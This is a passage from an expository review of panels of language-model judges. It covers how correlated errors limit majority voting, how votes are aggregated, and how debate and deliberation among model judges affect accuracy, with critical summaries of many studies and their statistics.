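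For the last column, Kohli estimated how often each judge gives each verdict when a given label is correct, separately for items that people found easy, middling and hard. A simulation then drew the nine verdicts independently at those rates and took the majority. The real panel fell short of the simulated panel's accuracy by 22 percentage points on MNLI, 14 on SNLI, 8 on AlphaNLI and 7 on RewardBench. On MNLI, shared difficulty accounted for only 7 percent of the shortfall, or 14 percent with ten levels of difficulty instead of three. But these levels reflect how much people disagreed about an item, and an item that nearly all the annotators found easy can still mislead every judge. The shortfall is therefore best read as the distance from an ideal, not as accuracy that a better-designed panel of these models could have recovered.

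Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the models' output made little difference, leaving the effective number on MNLI between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2 percent. Kohli suggests that shared reasoning amplifies shared errors.

Some judges even made the panel less accurate. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 points, and six of the nine possible removals raised it at least slightly. Gemini's errors overlapped heavily with those of Claude and GPT-4o, though it was not an especially weak judge. When three judges on a panel of nine err together, they need only two more votes for a majority.

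#### What unanimity is worth

Correlation also changes the meaning of agreement. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) worked out that a panel of independent judges would often split. With 20 judges that are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, but at least two judges dissent about 61 percent of the time. If a large panel rarely splits, its votes alone therefore give slight reason to suspect correlation. Easy questions also produce agreement, so Sasahara and colleagues advise allowing for them before blaming correlation.

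If all MNLI items were equally hard, nine independent judges as accurate as Kohli's would be unanimous on about 3 percent of them. Kohli's judges were unanimous on 32 percent. Easy items must explain part of this gap, but they can't explain the errors. The judges' unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, while Kohli calculates that unanimous verdicts from independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02 percent of the time. Unanimity was still a useful sign of confidence, since accuracy dropped to 63 percent when any judge dissented.

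#### The comparison with people

Human annotators had effective numbers between 4.0 and 5.8, roughly double those of the models, which Kohli takes as a sign that the deficit is specific to language models. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kohli simulated ten annotators for each item by drawing labels from the pool of 100, rather than following individual annotators. The simulated annotators are independent once the item is fixed, but real colleagues with similar training might not be. Adjusting from ten judges to nine by the Kish formula would lower the human figures only slightly, to between 3.9 and 5.5.

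The answer key also favours the human annotators. It is the most common label in the same pool, so the group is right by definition on every item. A misconception shared by the 100 annotators would become the correct answer, while models can lose marks for one they share. The comparison shows that the models' errors are more alike than individual annotators' departures from their own majority, but it can't show that a human panel would make fewer shared mistakes by some outside standard.

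#### Cleverer ways of counting votes

Kohli also tried to recover the lost accuracy by changing the aggregation rule. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error pattern from the votes alone, without labels, and discounts judges accordingly. It lowered accuracy on MNLI to 70.7 percent and helped most on AlphaNLI, where it reached 89.5 percent and closed about a tenth of the gap to independent voting. Weighting each judge by its known accuracy added 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing elsewhere. A third rule, which used the correlations between judges to give redundant ones less weight, reached 94.1 percent on RewardBench but fell to 86.2 percent on AlphaNLI, below a plain majority vote.

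Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation goes a little too far, although no rule can pick out the right label when every judge has given the same wrong one. Giving all the weight to one judge is also a weighting scheme, and on SNLI it would have closed nearly half of the gap if anyone had known which judge to choose. Weights proportional to accuracy do so little because the judges' accuracies are close together. On MNLI they range from 64 to 72 percent, so the weighted vote almost always has the same winner as the unweighted one.

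### The best judge in hindsight

The best single judge is a demanding standard, because identifying it requires scoring all nine judges against the correct labels. The best judge also changed with the task, from Qwen3-32B on MNLI to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. For someone without labels, a judge picked at random is a fairer comparison. The nine judges averaged 67.5 percent on MNLI, so the majority vote beat a random pick by 4.5 points on average.

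Kohli's result is largely compatible with the earlier success of panels, because the panel in the 2024 study did not have to beat its own best member. Kohli describes the baseline in that study as the average individual judge, while Verga and colleagues describe it as a single large model such as GPT-4. A panel protects against a poor choice of judge and needs no labels. If a few hundred labelled items from the task are available, using them to pick one strong judge may be both cheaper and more accurate. On SNLI, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points on 1,000 items, a gap too large to be explained by lucky selection.

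### Ambiguous items and wrong answer keys

Some of the shared errors may be defensible answers. Of the 51 MNLI items on which all nine judges missed the majority label, 36 came from the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most, and on 22 of them no label had the support of half the annotators. A judge that picks a label chosen by a large minority of annotators on such an item is not clearly wrong, and all nine judges may pick it for the same good reason.

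Ambiguity accounts for some of the correlation on MNLI, but probably not for most of it. If it accounted for all of the overlap, the overlap should nearly vanish on clear items. Kohli found an effective number of 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, which is higher than 2.18 but still far below nine. The RewardBench result also supports this conclusion, because its pairs have fixed correct answers and its effective number was the lowest of all.

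Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the answers of 37 models to more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of those cases the models' answer was correct, because either the key was mistaken or the question had more than one correct option. Such cases are rare, but when a whole panel disagrees with the label, the label is worth checking first.

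### Where shared errors come from

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for the sources of the overlap across more than 350 models. Using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 349 models and one with 71, they measured how often two models that were both wrong had picked the same wrong option. This happened 42 percent of the time on the larger leaderboard and 60 percent on the smaller, compared with the 13 and 33 percent expected from random picking. The results show that models favor particular wrong answers, but these rates can't go into the Kish formula, which requires the rate at which two judges are wrong on the same items, whatever wrong answers they give.

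Common origins explain part of this. On the larger leaderboard, two models from the same company matched on their errors about 7 points more often than other pairs, and two with the same base architecture about 8 points more often. On the smaller one, sharing a company made a difference of only 2 points, and accuracy mattered more. By Kim and colleagues' regression, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average would match on about 74 percent of shared errors, compared with 60 percent for an average pair. Better judges will therefore not necessarily make more independent panels. One plausible reason is that good models have stopped making careless mistakes and mostly miss questions where the common sources are misleading or the tempting answer is wrong.

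Kohli's correlations are consistent with this. On MNLI, errors were only slightly more correlated between judges from the same family (about 0.44) than between judges from different families (0.39). The three most similar pairs each combined judges from different families, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of judges was 1.93, lower than the 2.09 for an average panel of seven.

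Judges can also share errors with the model they are grading. Kim and colleagues had the strongest model from each company grade other models' answers. Each judge overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself, and it often overrated models from its own company the most. If the judges on a panel shared a misconception, they would all approve a wrong answer based on it.

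How much shared error costs depends on the judges' accuracy as well as on their correlation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that check the same claims, and defined false agreement as the case where both accept a claim that is false. If the two models wrongly accept a share p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

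false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is what the correlation adds. Suppose each model accepts 20 percent of false claims. If the models were independent, both would accept a false claim 4 percent of the time. At a correlation of 0.36, both would accept 9.8 percent of false claims, and at 0.26, 8.2 percent. If each model accepted only 15 percent and the correlation stayed at 0.36, both would accept 6.8 percent.

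The two correlations in this example are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured across 15 open-weight models, one for pairs within the same family and one for pairs from different families. Instead of using the models' written verdicts, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from each model's internal activity whether it represented a claim as true. Pairing models from different families rather than the same family reduced false agreement from 9.8 to 8.9 percent of false claims with one type of probe, but raised it from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another. Choosing a partner from a different family can lower the correlation but also bring in a less accurate model, and then the two effects cancel.

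All of this overlap exists before any judge reads another's evaluation. Discussion can make judges converge further, but a second layer starts from first-layer evaluations that already share many errors.

### Malfunctions and three-judge panels

Acharya and colleagues had 13 open-weight judges, with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters, give answers numerical scores for attributes such as helpfulness and correctness. The judges' scores had average correlations of 0.49 on two benchmarks and 0.71 on a third. With these correlations, the Kish formula limits a panel of any size to the equivalent of about 2.0 and 1.4 independent judges, respectively. Acharya and colleagues use these limits to justify panels of three.

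But those are correlations between scores, and the formula requires correlations between errors. Two perfect judges would give identical scores, with a correlation of 1, yet make no errors. The same paper also reports a more suitable measure, which counts a judge as successful on an item if its score falls within a fixed distance of the reference score, then correlates the successes and failures of two judges across items. That correlation was between 0.45 and 0.53 on the two benchmarks for which it was computed, so three judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The conclusion barely changes, and it roughly agrees with Kohli's despite the different models and tasks.

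There is less direct evidence on panel size. Acharya and colleagues found that errors fell sharply between one judge and three and then levelled off, but the largest panel in that comparison had four judges. The only evidence of levelling off is therefore the step from three judges to four.

Their main concern is a different kind of error, in which a judge's output is unusable, such as a refusal or a badly formatted reply, and the software records a score of zero. This happened on 0.6 percent of items on one benchmark and 3.4 percent on another, and the smallest judge failed on a third of the multilingual items. Averaging over more judges does not remove this error. If every judge fails 6 percent of the time and the true score is 3, the average is 0.18 too low on a panel of any size.

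Acharya and colleagues replace the average with the geometric median, the point whose total distance to all the judges' scores is smallest. A single outlying score shifts it much less than it shifts an average. When they overwrote 30 percent of the outputs with random extreme scores, a panel of three small judges had a typical error of 1.18 points with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the average. On clean data the geometric median was slightly less accurate, with errors at most 6.4 percent larger. The overwriting was artificial and far more frequent than most natural failures, so the benefit in ordinary use is probably smaller.

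This success of a better aggregation rule is consistent with the failures that Kohli reports. The rule can use the other judges' verdicts to overrule a judge that fails alone, but it has no correct verdict to draw on when all of them misread an item in the same way.

### Scoring an answer and finding its faults

The discussion so far has covered only the panel's verdict. Judges also give reasons and point out faults, and adding judges keeps helping with these at larger panel sizes than it does with the verdict.

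In *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries*, Jung and Na (2026) gave 32 judges different personas, such as a retired nurse, a game developer or a chief technology officer. Each judge held its own conversation with a chatbot on each of 15 tasks, scored the chatbot and noted any issues. The researchers merged notes that described the same issue, then compared panels of one to 32 judges.

| Judges | Reliability of the average score |
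|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.77 |
| 16 | 0.87 |
| 32 | 0.93 |

Reliability here is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in a panel's average scores that reflects differences between tasks rather than chance effects of particular judges and conversations. Jung and Na describe its growth as logarithmic, but it follows the standard Spearman–Brown formula, which gives a panel of k judges a reliability of kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ is the reliability of a single judge. With the column's first entry, ρ = 0.29, the formula reproduces the other figures to within rounding.

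The expression is the Kish formula multiplied by ρ, but here a high correlation is desirable because it means the judges agree on which tasks the chatbot handled badly. However, the measure also counts shared bias as agreement. If all the judges favoured long replies, and some tasks led to longer replies than others, that bias would raise the reliability.

The number of distinct issues found grew roughly in proportion to the number of judges raised to the power 0.69, so each doubling of the panel multiplied it by about 1.6. Eight judges reached 82 percent of the full panel's reliability but found only 42 percent of its issues. Jung and Na's explanation is that a few judges find the common issues quickly, while rare ones turn up only after many conversations, much as a naturalist in a forest sees the common species first.

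Neither curve depended on the personas. In a control run, 32 identical judges without personas had almost the same reliability, rising from 0.30 to 0.93, and the number of issues they found grew as the 0.67 power of the number of judges. In both runs, each judge had its own conversation with the chatbot and so saw separate evidence. Judges that all read one fixed answer have fewer faults to find, so their lists of issues would presumably stop growing sooner. No one checked whether the recorded issues were real, so some of those found later may be false alarms.

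The useful width of a panel depends on its purpose. Jung and Na recommend four judges for routine monitoring, where a rough score is enough to catch a sudden decline, and eight to twelve for periodic audits. Before a product launch, they recommend running a human study alongside the panel, because people and models notice different problems.

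## What further rounds of discussion have done to accuracy

Discussion might correct mistakes that extra judges in a single layer only repeat. Experimenters have compared panels that discuss each item against three baselines: a single judge, a vote without discussion among the same number of judges, and the same panel after fewer rounds. The comparison with a single judge gives the weakest evidence about discussion, because a panel can outperform one judge through its extra votes alone.

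### Discussing panels against a single judge

*ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) came out in August 2023, the same month as WideDeep. It had two copies of one model discuss each of the 80 items on which Wang and colleagues had tested FairEval. The copies had different roles and took turns, speaking twice each. With ChatGPT in both roles, the pair matched the human label on 48 items, compared with 43 for a single ChatGPT judge. With GPT-4, the pair matched it on 51 items and a single judge on 49.

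Luck could explain both gains. Even if the ChatGPT pair had corrected five items and made no correct ones wrong, chance would produce a split that one-sided about one time in 16. On a second benchmark, in which judges scored 360 chatbot replies, the average rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.544 to 0.552 for ChatGPT and from 0.658 to 0.684 for GPT-4. But for GPT-4's scores of how well a reply used the supplied facts, the correlation fell from 0.774 to 0.722.

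When Chan and colleagues gave both ChatGPT judges the same role, the pair got 43 items right, no more than one judge alone. They concluded that different roles are essential. Removing roles from WideDeep also lowered accuracy, but each effect was only about five items. With more roles, the number of correct items peaked at 50 with three or four judges and fell with five.

The order of speaking may matter as much as the roles. Because the judges take turns, the second reads the first's evaluation before giving its own verdict, so this design has no separate first layer. Chan and colleagues also tried three judges that wrote at the same time, which is much closer to WideDeep's layers. These judges got 44 items right, one more than a single judge, and still got 44 when another model summarised each round. Three judges who took turns got 48 right in this comparison but 50 in the test of different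 numbers of roles. The set-up appears to be the same in both, so a difference of two items on this benchmark means very little.

*CollabEval* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, with judges drawn from four models: Mistral Large, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. The judges first evaluate each item separately and discuss it only if they disagree. If they still disagree after the discussion, a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acts as a meta-judge, reading everything and making the decision.

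The judges scored 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria. On relevance, the system matched the human score for 49.5 percent of summaries, while the best single judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, matched it for 47.7 percent. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.25 percentage points. The system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Qian and colleagues did not test as a single judge, so the small gain may come from the stronger model rather than the discussion.

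On the other criteria, the system beat the best single judge by 1.5 points for coherence and 0.1 for fluency, but it scored 48.2 percent for factual consistency, while Mistral Large alone scored 55.9. That gap, about 123 summaries, is far too large to be chance. On two sets of 1,000 chatbot comparisons, the system beat the best single judge by 0.5 and 1.0 points, both less than one standard error.

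He and colleagues tested a more recent model, GPT-5.4-mini, in a system called CodeVisionary. Its judges write separate reports on a piece of software and then negotiate a common score, with more than ten rounds of interaction per item. They used a smaller model because so many calls to a frontier model would have cost too much. They compared the system with a single GPT-5.4-mini judge on a scale where 0 is random scoring and 1 is the level of agreement among human raters.

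The negotiating judges scored higher in six of nine comparisons and lower in three. Their clearest gains were in judging whether code summaries were concise, where the score rose from −0.32 to 0.05 for Java and from 0.12 to 0.49 for Python. Their score for judging the fluency of Java summaries fell from 0.38 to 0.20. For commit messages, the judges improved at rating how well a message described a change (0.61 to 0.76) but seemed to get worse at rating how well it explained the reason (0.62 to 0.53). He and colleagues found no consistent gain. The two set-ups also use different prompts, so even the clear differences may not come from negotiation.

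### The same number of judges with and without discussion

*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares discussion with voting more directly. Seven copies of one model, all with the same prompt, read one another's verdicts and reasons for up to ten rounds. The baseline was a majority vote of seven copies that never communicated. From the second pass on, the prompt included an instruction to consider the other evaluations but make an independent assessment. Discussion of an item ended as soon as all seven judges agreed.

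In two of the six datasets, JudgeBench and LLMBar, the judge chooses the better of two answers. In TruthfulQA, it picks the true answer from three, and in the part of BIG-Bench used here, it decides whether statements about sport are plausible. MLLM-Judge and JudgeAnything involve images. The table shows how many percentage points discussion added to the accuracy of the vote.

| Model | BIG-Bench | JudgeBench | LLMBar | TruthfulQA | MLLM-Judge | JudgeAnything |
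|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | +0.8 | +1.9 | +4.1 | +2.3 | +1.3 | +2.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.3 | +2.1 | +1.0 | +1.5 | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −4.4 | +0.2 | +3.6 | −3.9 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −7.8 | −1.9 | +2.3 | +1.4 | not tested | not tested |

Discussion did better than the vote in 15 of the 22 cases, worse in six and equally well in one. The average gain was only 0.3 points, because the largest losses were bigger than the largest gains.

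Hu and colleagues label the margin beside each accuracy a standard error, but it is about twice the standard error. For an accuracy of 59 percent on JudgeBench's 620 items, the standard error is 2.0 points, while the printed figure is 3.9, the usual 95 percent margin. Most of the changes in the table are smaller than these margins. A proper paired test is impossible, as it was for WideDeep, because the paper does not report how many verdicts changed in each direction.

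Discussion lowered the Llama-3.1-8B panel's accuracy on BIG-Bench from 81.8 to 74.0 percent, a loss of 78 out of about 1,000 statements. The drop is significant no matter how many verdicts changed, and it left the panel below the 78.7 percent that a single copy scored. Qwen-2.5-7B also ended below a single copy on BIG-Bench and TruthfulQA. In these three cases, discussion more than erased the accuracy gained by voting.

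No single gain is as well supported as that loss. The largest is Gemini's 4.1 points on LLMBar. That is about 17 items if the panel judged each of the 419 items once, and it would be statistically significant only if discussion changed no more than about 75 verdicts. But Gemini gained on all six datasets. If discussion had no effect, all six changes would go the same way about one time in 32, so discussion probably helps this model modestly.

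Hu and colleagues suggest that discussion helps most on complex tasks, and that a vote is enough where judges mostly agree from the start. That could explain why discussion sometimes adds nothing, but not why it made Llama and Qwen so much worse. Their theorem that discussion beats a majority vote evidently rests on assumptions that fail in such cases. Model strength does not explain the pattern well either, since Gemma-3-4B, the smallest model, never lost accuracy.

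The form of the discussion also affected accuracy. Hu and colleagues ran another system with Gemini in which some copies of the model had to argue for opposite verdicts and another copy decided. It did worse than a single judge on four of five datasets, including JudgeBench, where it scored 60.7 percent and the single judge scored 63.7. Hu and colleagues suspect that equal time for both sides gives the wrong side too good a chance to persuade.

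#### How a discussion changes the verdict

On JudgeBench, the number of correct judges per item at first varied widely between zero and seven. By the second round, the judges were either all correct or all wrong on most items. Hu and colleagues saw similar convergence on the other datasets.

Convergence alone does not change accuracy. If three of seven judges join the other four, the majority verdict stays the same, whether it was right or wrong. On questions with two possible answers, discussion changes the verdict only when the minority wins over enough of the majority, which raises accuracy if the minority was right and lowers it if the majority was. If the Llama panels started from votes like those in the baseline, at least 78 correct majorities on BIG-Bench must have ended up wrong.

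Hu and colleagues tried to preserve more viewpoints by passing on only five of the seven evaluations, chosen to cover as many different answers as possible. Accuracy rose in 10 of the 22 cases and fell in 12. When they varied the number of judges from three to eleven, all copies of Gemma, accuracy after discussion showed no steady trend on any dataset.

### Deliberation after hearing a debate

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied two kinds of discussion in sequence in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In the debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, and the judges only read. In deliberation, the judges discussed the question among themselves. Only deliberation adds depth, because judges read other judges' evaluations only at that stage. Each judge chose a statement before the debate, after it, and again after deliberation,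 so the effects of the two stages can be separated.

The experiment used 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false statement, about ten technologies such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. Each model judge's instructions included a general belief about the technology. "Grounded" judges were given a true belief, such as that supersonic aircraft exist, while "erroneous" judges were given a false one, such as that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The false belief makes the false statement seem more plausible.

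Every debate went to two panels, one with a grounded majority and one with an erroneous majority, each by a margin of one judge. Average accuracy therefore started near 50 percent by design. The judges gave their main points in the first round of deliberation, replied to one another in the second, and gave a verdict in the third after reading the whole exchange. The following figures are for panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that did not have to reach a consensus.

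| Judges | Before the debate | After the debate | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 91.2% | 97.1% | 84.7% |
| Erroneous | 10.9% | 3.9% | 15.3% |
| All | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |

Grounded judges' accuracy rose six points after the debate, then fell twelve when they deliberated. Erroneous judges' accuracy fell after the debate and rose after deliberation. The debate moved each group towards its assigned belief, deliberation brought the two groups closer together again, and overall accuracy barely changed.

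Carro and colleagues attribute the second movement to conformity. During deliberation, 25 percent of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8 percent of judges in the majority. Minority judges who had the correct answer gave it up 26 percent of the time, while those who had a wrong answer adopted the correct one only 18 percent of the time. When the judges had to reach a consensus, 54 percent of the minority switched, and the accuracy of the group's decision fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. A vote taken after the debate, without deliberation, was 53.8 percent accurate.

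Human judges gained much more from the debate but nothing from deliberation. In groups of two to four people, accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 percent after the debate and was 62.2 percent after the group deliberated. These percentages are consistent with 127 participants, so the drop after deliberation would amount to one person. The contrast in the paper's title therefore applies to hearing a debate, while people and same-model panels seem fairly similar in how deliberation among judges affects them.

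In a study by Carro and colleagues, deliberation helped mixed panels more than panels of identical models. It raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent in panels of seven judges drawn from five models and given different personas. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9 to 48.1 percent, a change that could be chance. The difference between the two kinds of panel is statistically significant, but it could come from the models or from the personas.

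These percentages also measure the accuracy of individual judges, not of the panel. If five of seven judges are right and discussion persuades the other two, the judges' average accuracy rises from 71 to 100 percent, even though a majority vote would have been right before the discussion. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in mixed panels, so their result does not establish that deliberation beats voting in those panels.

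The assigned beliefs limit what the experiment can show about ordinary judging. Judges were told to answer from their assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons, so some changes may reflect how a model reconciled those two instructions. The design also made wrong majorities as common as right ones. In a panel whose majority is usually right, the same conformity would more often change wrong answers to right ones.

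### The first exchange and the later ones

If discussion helps, the benefit may come almost entirely from the first time the judges read one another's comments. Chan and colleagues increased the number of turns for two ChatGPT judges and found no clear upward trend. They suggested that the growing length of the prompt was the cause, since each judge receives everything the others have said so far and models can have more trouble using long texts.

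The prompt-length explanation competes with the idea that deeper layers become homogeneous. Chan and colleagues did not test prompt length separately, and in their system the judges could grow more alike while the prompts grew longer. Prompt length is a poor explanation for WideDeep, however, because its third-layer judges receive only the second layer's evaluations. Their prompts were therefore about as long as the second-layer judges' prompts, unless the second layer's evaluations were much longer than the first layer's.

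Qian and colleagues varied the number of discussion rounds directly, with judges again assessing the relevance of the 1,600 summaries. Accuracy was 49.4 percent with one round, 49.5 with two and 48.5 with three. The judges got about two more summaries right with two rounds than with one, and 16 fewer with three than with two. By McNemar's test, a net loss of 16 is significant only if no more than 66 verdicts (4 percent) changed between right and wrong. The evidence is weaker still because the summaries come from only 100 articles, and judges may make the same mistake on several summaries of one article.

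According to Qian and colleagues, the judges exchange most of their useful insights early, and later rounds add little. The flat accuracy figures are consistent with that. As further evidence, they report that the system's errors were more often small than those of single judges, but this does not compare one round with another. The experiment also does not show how the first exchange affected accuracy, because even the one-round version includes it and the paper gives no accuracy for the separate evaluations alone.

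The effect of further rounds is easier to separate in the results for Gemini-2.0-Flash, because Hu and colleagues report the model's accuracy with a plain vote, a discussion of exactly three rounds and one of up to ten.

| Dataset | Vote without discussion | Three rounds | Up to ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench | 81.5% | 81.4% | 82.3% |
| JudgeBench | 66.1% | 67.6% | 68.1% |
| LLMBar | 77.8% | 81.3% | 81.8% |
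| TruthfulQA | 72.0% | 73.4% | 74.3% |
| MLLM-Judge | 68.0% | 68.2% | 69.3% |
| JudgeAnything | 83.5% | 85.1% | 85.7% |

The first three rounds added 1.4 points on average and the remaining seven added 0.7, so the early gain per round was more than four times the later one. The paper does not give the accuracy after a single round. But the judges' verdicts changed most at the start, and on JudgeBench they had largely converged by the second round, so much of the early gain probably came from the first exchange or two.

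Unlike WideDeep's third layer, the later rounds did no visible harm. Hu and colleagues also measured accuracy when they stopped all 22 discussions early, after two to eight rounds. It was slightly lower than after the full ten rounds in 18 cases and equal in four, with an average loss of 0.3 points and a maximum of 1.0. Even Llama's panel on BIG-Bench recovered slightly, from 73.7 percent after seven rounds to 74.0 after ten, so its large loss must have come earlier.

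These results complicate the homogeneity explanation, because the judges were already very similar by the second round, yet their accuracy did not fall afterwards. Once a panel agrees, it has little disagreement left to help it correct a mistake, which would explain why accuracy levels off. For accuracy to decline, something else has to happen, such as judges abandoning correct verdicts. The design also gave some protection against a decline, because discussion ended once the judges agreed, so later rounds could not overturn a unanimous correct verdict. The pseudocode also passes on only the previous round's evaluations, so the prompts did not necessarily grow longer with each round.

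### Deciding when to stop

Most of these systems stop discussing an item when the judges agree. Checking for agreement takes little compute and doesn't require correct answers, but it also ends discussions in which every judge is wrong. Hu and colleagues added a second rule, which stops discussion once the judges' accuracy over a whole dataset has stabilized.

After each round, the program counts how many of the seven judges are right on each item, then fits a mixture of two beta-binomial distributions to these counts. A binomial distribution describes the number of correct judges when every judge has the same chance of being right on every item. A beta-binomial lets that chance vary between items. A mixture of two beta-binomials can represent a panel that is nearly always right on some items and nearly always wrong on others.

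The fitted curve yields an estimate of how the judges' chance of being right, ψ, is distributed across the items. The program compares this distribution with the one from the previous round:

Dₜ = max |Fₜ(ψ) − Fₜ₋₁(ψ)|

Here Fₜ(ψ) is the estimated share of items on which a judge's chance of being right is at most ψ after round t. Dₜ, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, is the largest gap between the two rounds' values of F at any ψ. On JudgeBench, Dₜ began between 0.25 and 0.45. The discussion stops when Dₜ has stayed below 0.05 for two rounds in a row, which happened after six rounds for Gemini on JudgeBench. A threshold of 0.20 would have stopped that discussion after four rounds, and a threshold of 0.01 would have allowed all ten.

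The rule uses fewer calls than always running ten rounds. It looks less useful compared with a fixed limit of three rounds, since Gemini's discussions ran for four to eight rounds under the rule and gained at most about 0.6 points over the three-round version.

The stopping rule also requires the correct label for every item, because it counts correct judges. A user could run it on a labelled sample and apply the resulting number of rounds to new items. But the rule detects only whether accuracy has stopped changing, not whether accuracy is high. For Llama on BIG-Bench, it stopped the discussion after seven rounds, when accuracy was eight points lower than a vote before the discussion would have achieved. Anyone with a labelled sample can compare these two accuracies directly to decide whether to hold the discussion at all.

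## Two theories of whether discussion improves a verdict

Discussion helped some panels a little and hurt others a lot, and two theories from 2025 offer reasons. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved that discussion leaves the members of a panel no more accurate on average, so any gain comes from voting. Hu and colleagues, whose judging experiments appear in the previous section, proved that discussion beats a vote. Both proofs are about idealised agents that answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again, but they make different assumptions about how the agents use what they read.

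### Agents that count answers

In the model of Choi and colleagues, an agent's belief is a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The agent gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. In every round, it reads its own latest answer and those of its neighbours, then adds one unit of weight to an answer each time that answer appears, regardless of the reasons behind it.

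Suppose the total weight is S and the right answer's share is p, so the right answer has weight pS. The agent now reads n answers. If its neighbours are on average as accurate as it is, it can expect np of them to be right. Its expected belief in the right answer is then

(pS + np) / (S + n) = p

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, such as a gambler's fortune in a fair game. The condition about neighbours holds for identical agents that all read one another, because their beliefs stay identical. It can fail if each agent reads only some of the others.

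A martingale can still move far from its starting value. Suppose five identical agents are each right 60 percent of the time, and their starting belief carries as much weight as one answer (0.6 for the right answer and 0.4 for the wrong one). After one round, the belief depends on how many of the five first answers were right.

| Right answers among the five | How often this happens | Belief in the right answer afterwards |
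|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 93% |
| 4 | 26% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 60% |
| 2 | 23% | 43% |
| 1 | 8% | 27% |
| 0 | 1% | 10% |

The average belief is still 60 percent, but the panels have moved apart, and later rounds build on the luck of the first.

Before the discussion, a majority vote of the five agents is right 68 percent of the time. After one round it is right only 65 percent of the time, because the same early luck now affects all five. In the model, beliefs settle before panels become unanimous. But if discussion did make 100 such panels unanimous without changing average accuracy, 60 would be right and 40 wrong, and a vote would be no better than a single agent. So discussion that leaves each agent's average accuracy unchanged still makes the panel's vote less accurate, because it reduces the independence that voting relies on.

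### Voting against discussion on exam questions

Choi and colleagues compared voting with discussion on seven sets of questions, using five copies of either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B. Six sets had checkable answers, in subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and formal logic. In the seventh, the agents judged which of two texts was more helpful or less harmful. The table gives average accuracy when every agent read all the others' answers.

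| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

For Qwen, the advantage of voting comes entirely from the 100 arithmetic questions, where the vote scored 99 percent and two rounds of discussion scored 76. On the other six sets, the vote averaged 73.2 percent and two rounds of discussion 73.4. For Llama, the vote stays about 2.5 points ahead of discussion even without the arithmetic questions.

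Choi and colleagues also tracked the agents' mean accuracy before voting, and describe it as essentially flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. That description fits most of the datasets, but on formal logic Qwen's mean fell from 49 percent in round one to 40 percent in round five. The round-one figures also seem to have been recorded after the first exchange, since a lone Qwen agent scored 81 percent on arithmetic and the round-one mean was 54 percent. If so, the first exchange sharply reduced accuracy on arithmetic, which a theory that predicts no change can't explain.

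Another experiment froze an agent's answer as soon as it was right. After five rounds, Qwen's average rose to 82.9 percent, well above the vote. This method requires knowing the answers in advance, and it also locks in lucky guesses, especially when there are only two options. A usable substitute let an agent keep its answer whenever it matched the previous round's majority. This reached about 76.3 percent after two rounds, better than ordinary discussion but slightly below a plain vote.

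### Agents that infer what the task means

The agents of Hu and colleagues treat each response as evidence about a hidden interpretation of the task. Take the earlier question of whether 3.8 or 3.11 is larger. An agent might read these as decimals, or as version numbers, in which case 3.11 comes later. A response that compares 0.80 with 0.11 is far more likely to come from an agent that has decimals in mind, so it should move readers towards that interpretation. By Bayes' rule,

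P(θ | x, z₁, …, zₙ) ∝ P(θ) · P(x | θ) · P(z₁ | θ) · … · P(zₙ | θ)

where θ is an interpretation, x is the task and the z's are the responses. A response is "strongly consistent" with the true interpretation if it is more probable under that interpretation than under any other.

Hu and colleagues state two theorems. Under the first, agents that read at least one strongly consistent response are more accurate in the next round than agents that read none. Under the second, the outcome of the discussion is right more often than the initial majority vote. The second theorem has five main assumptions:

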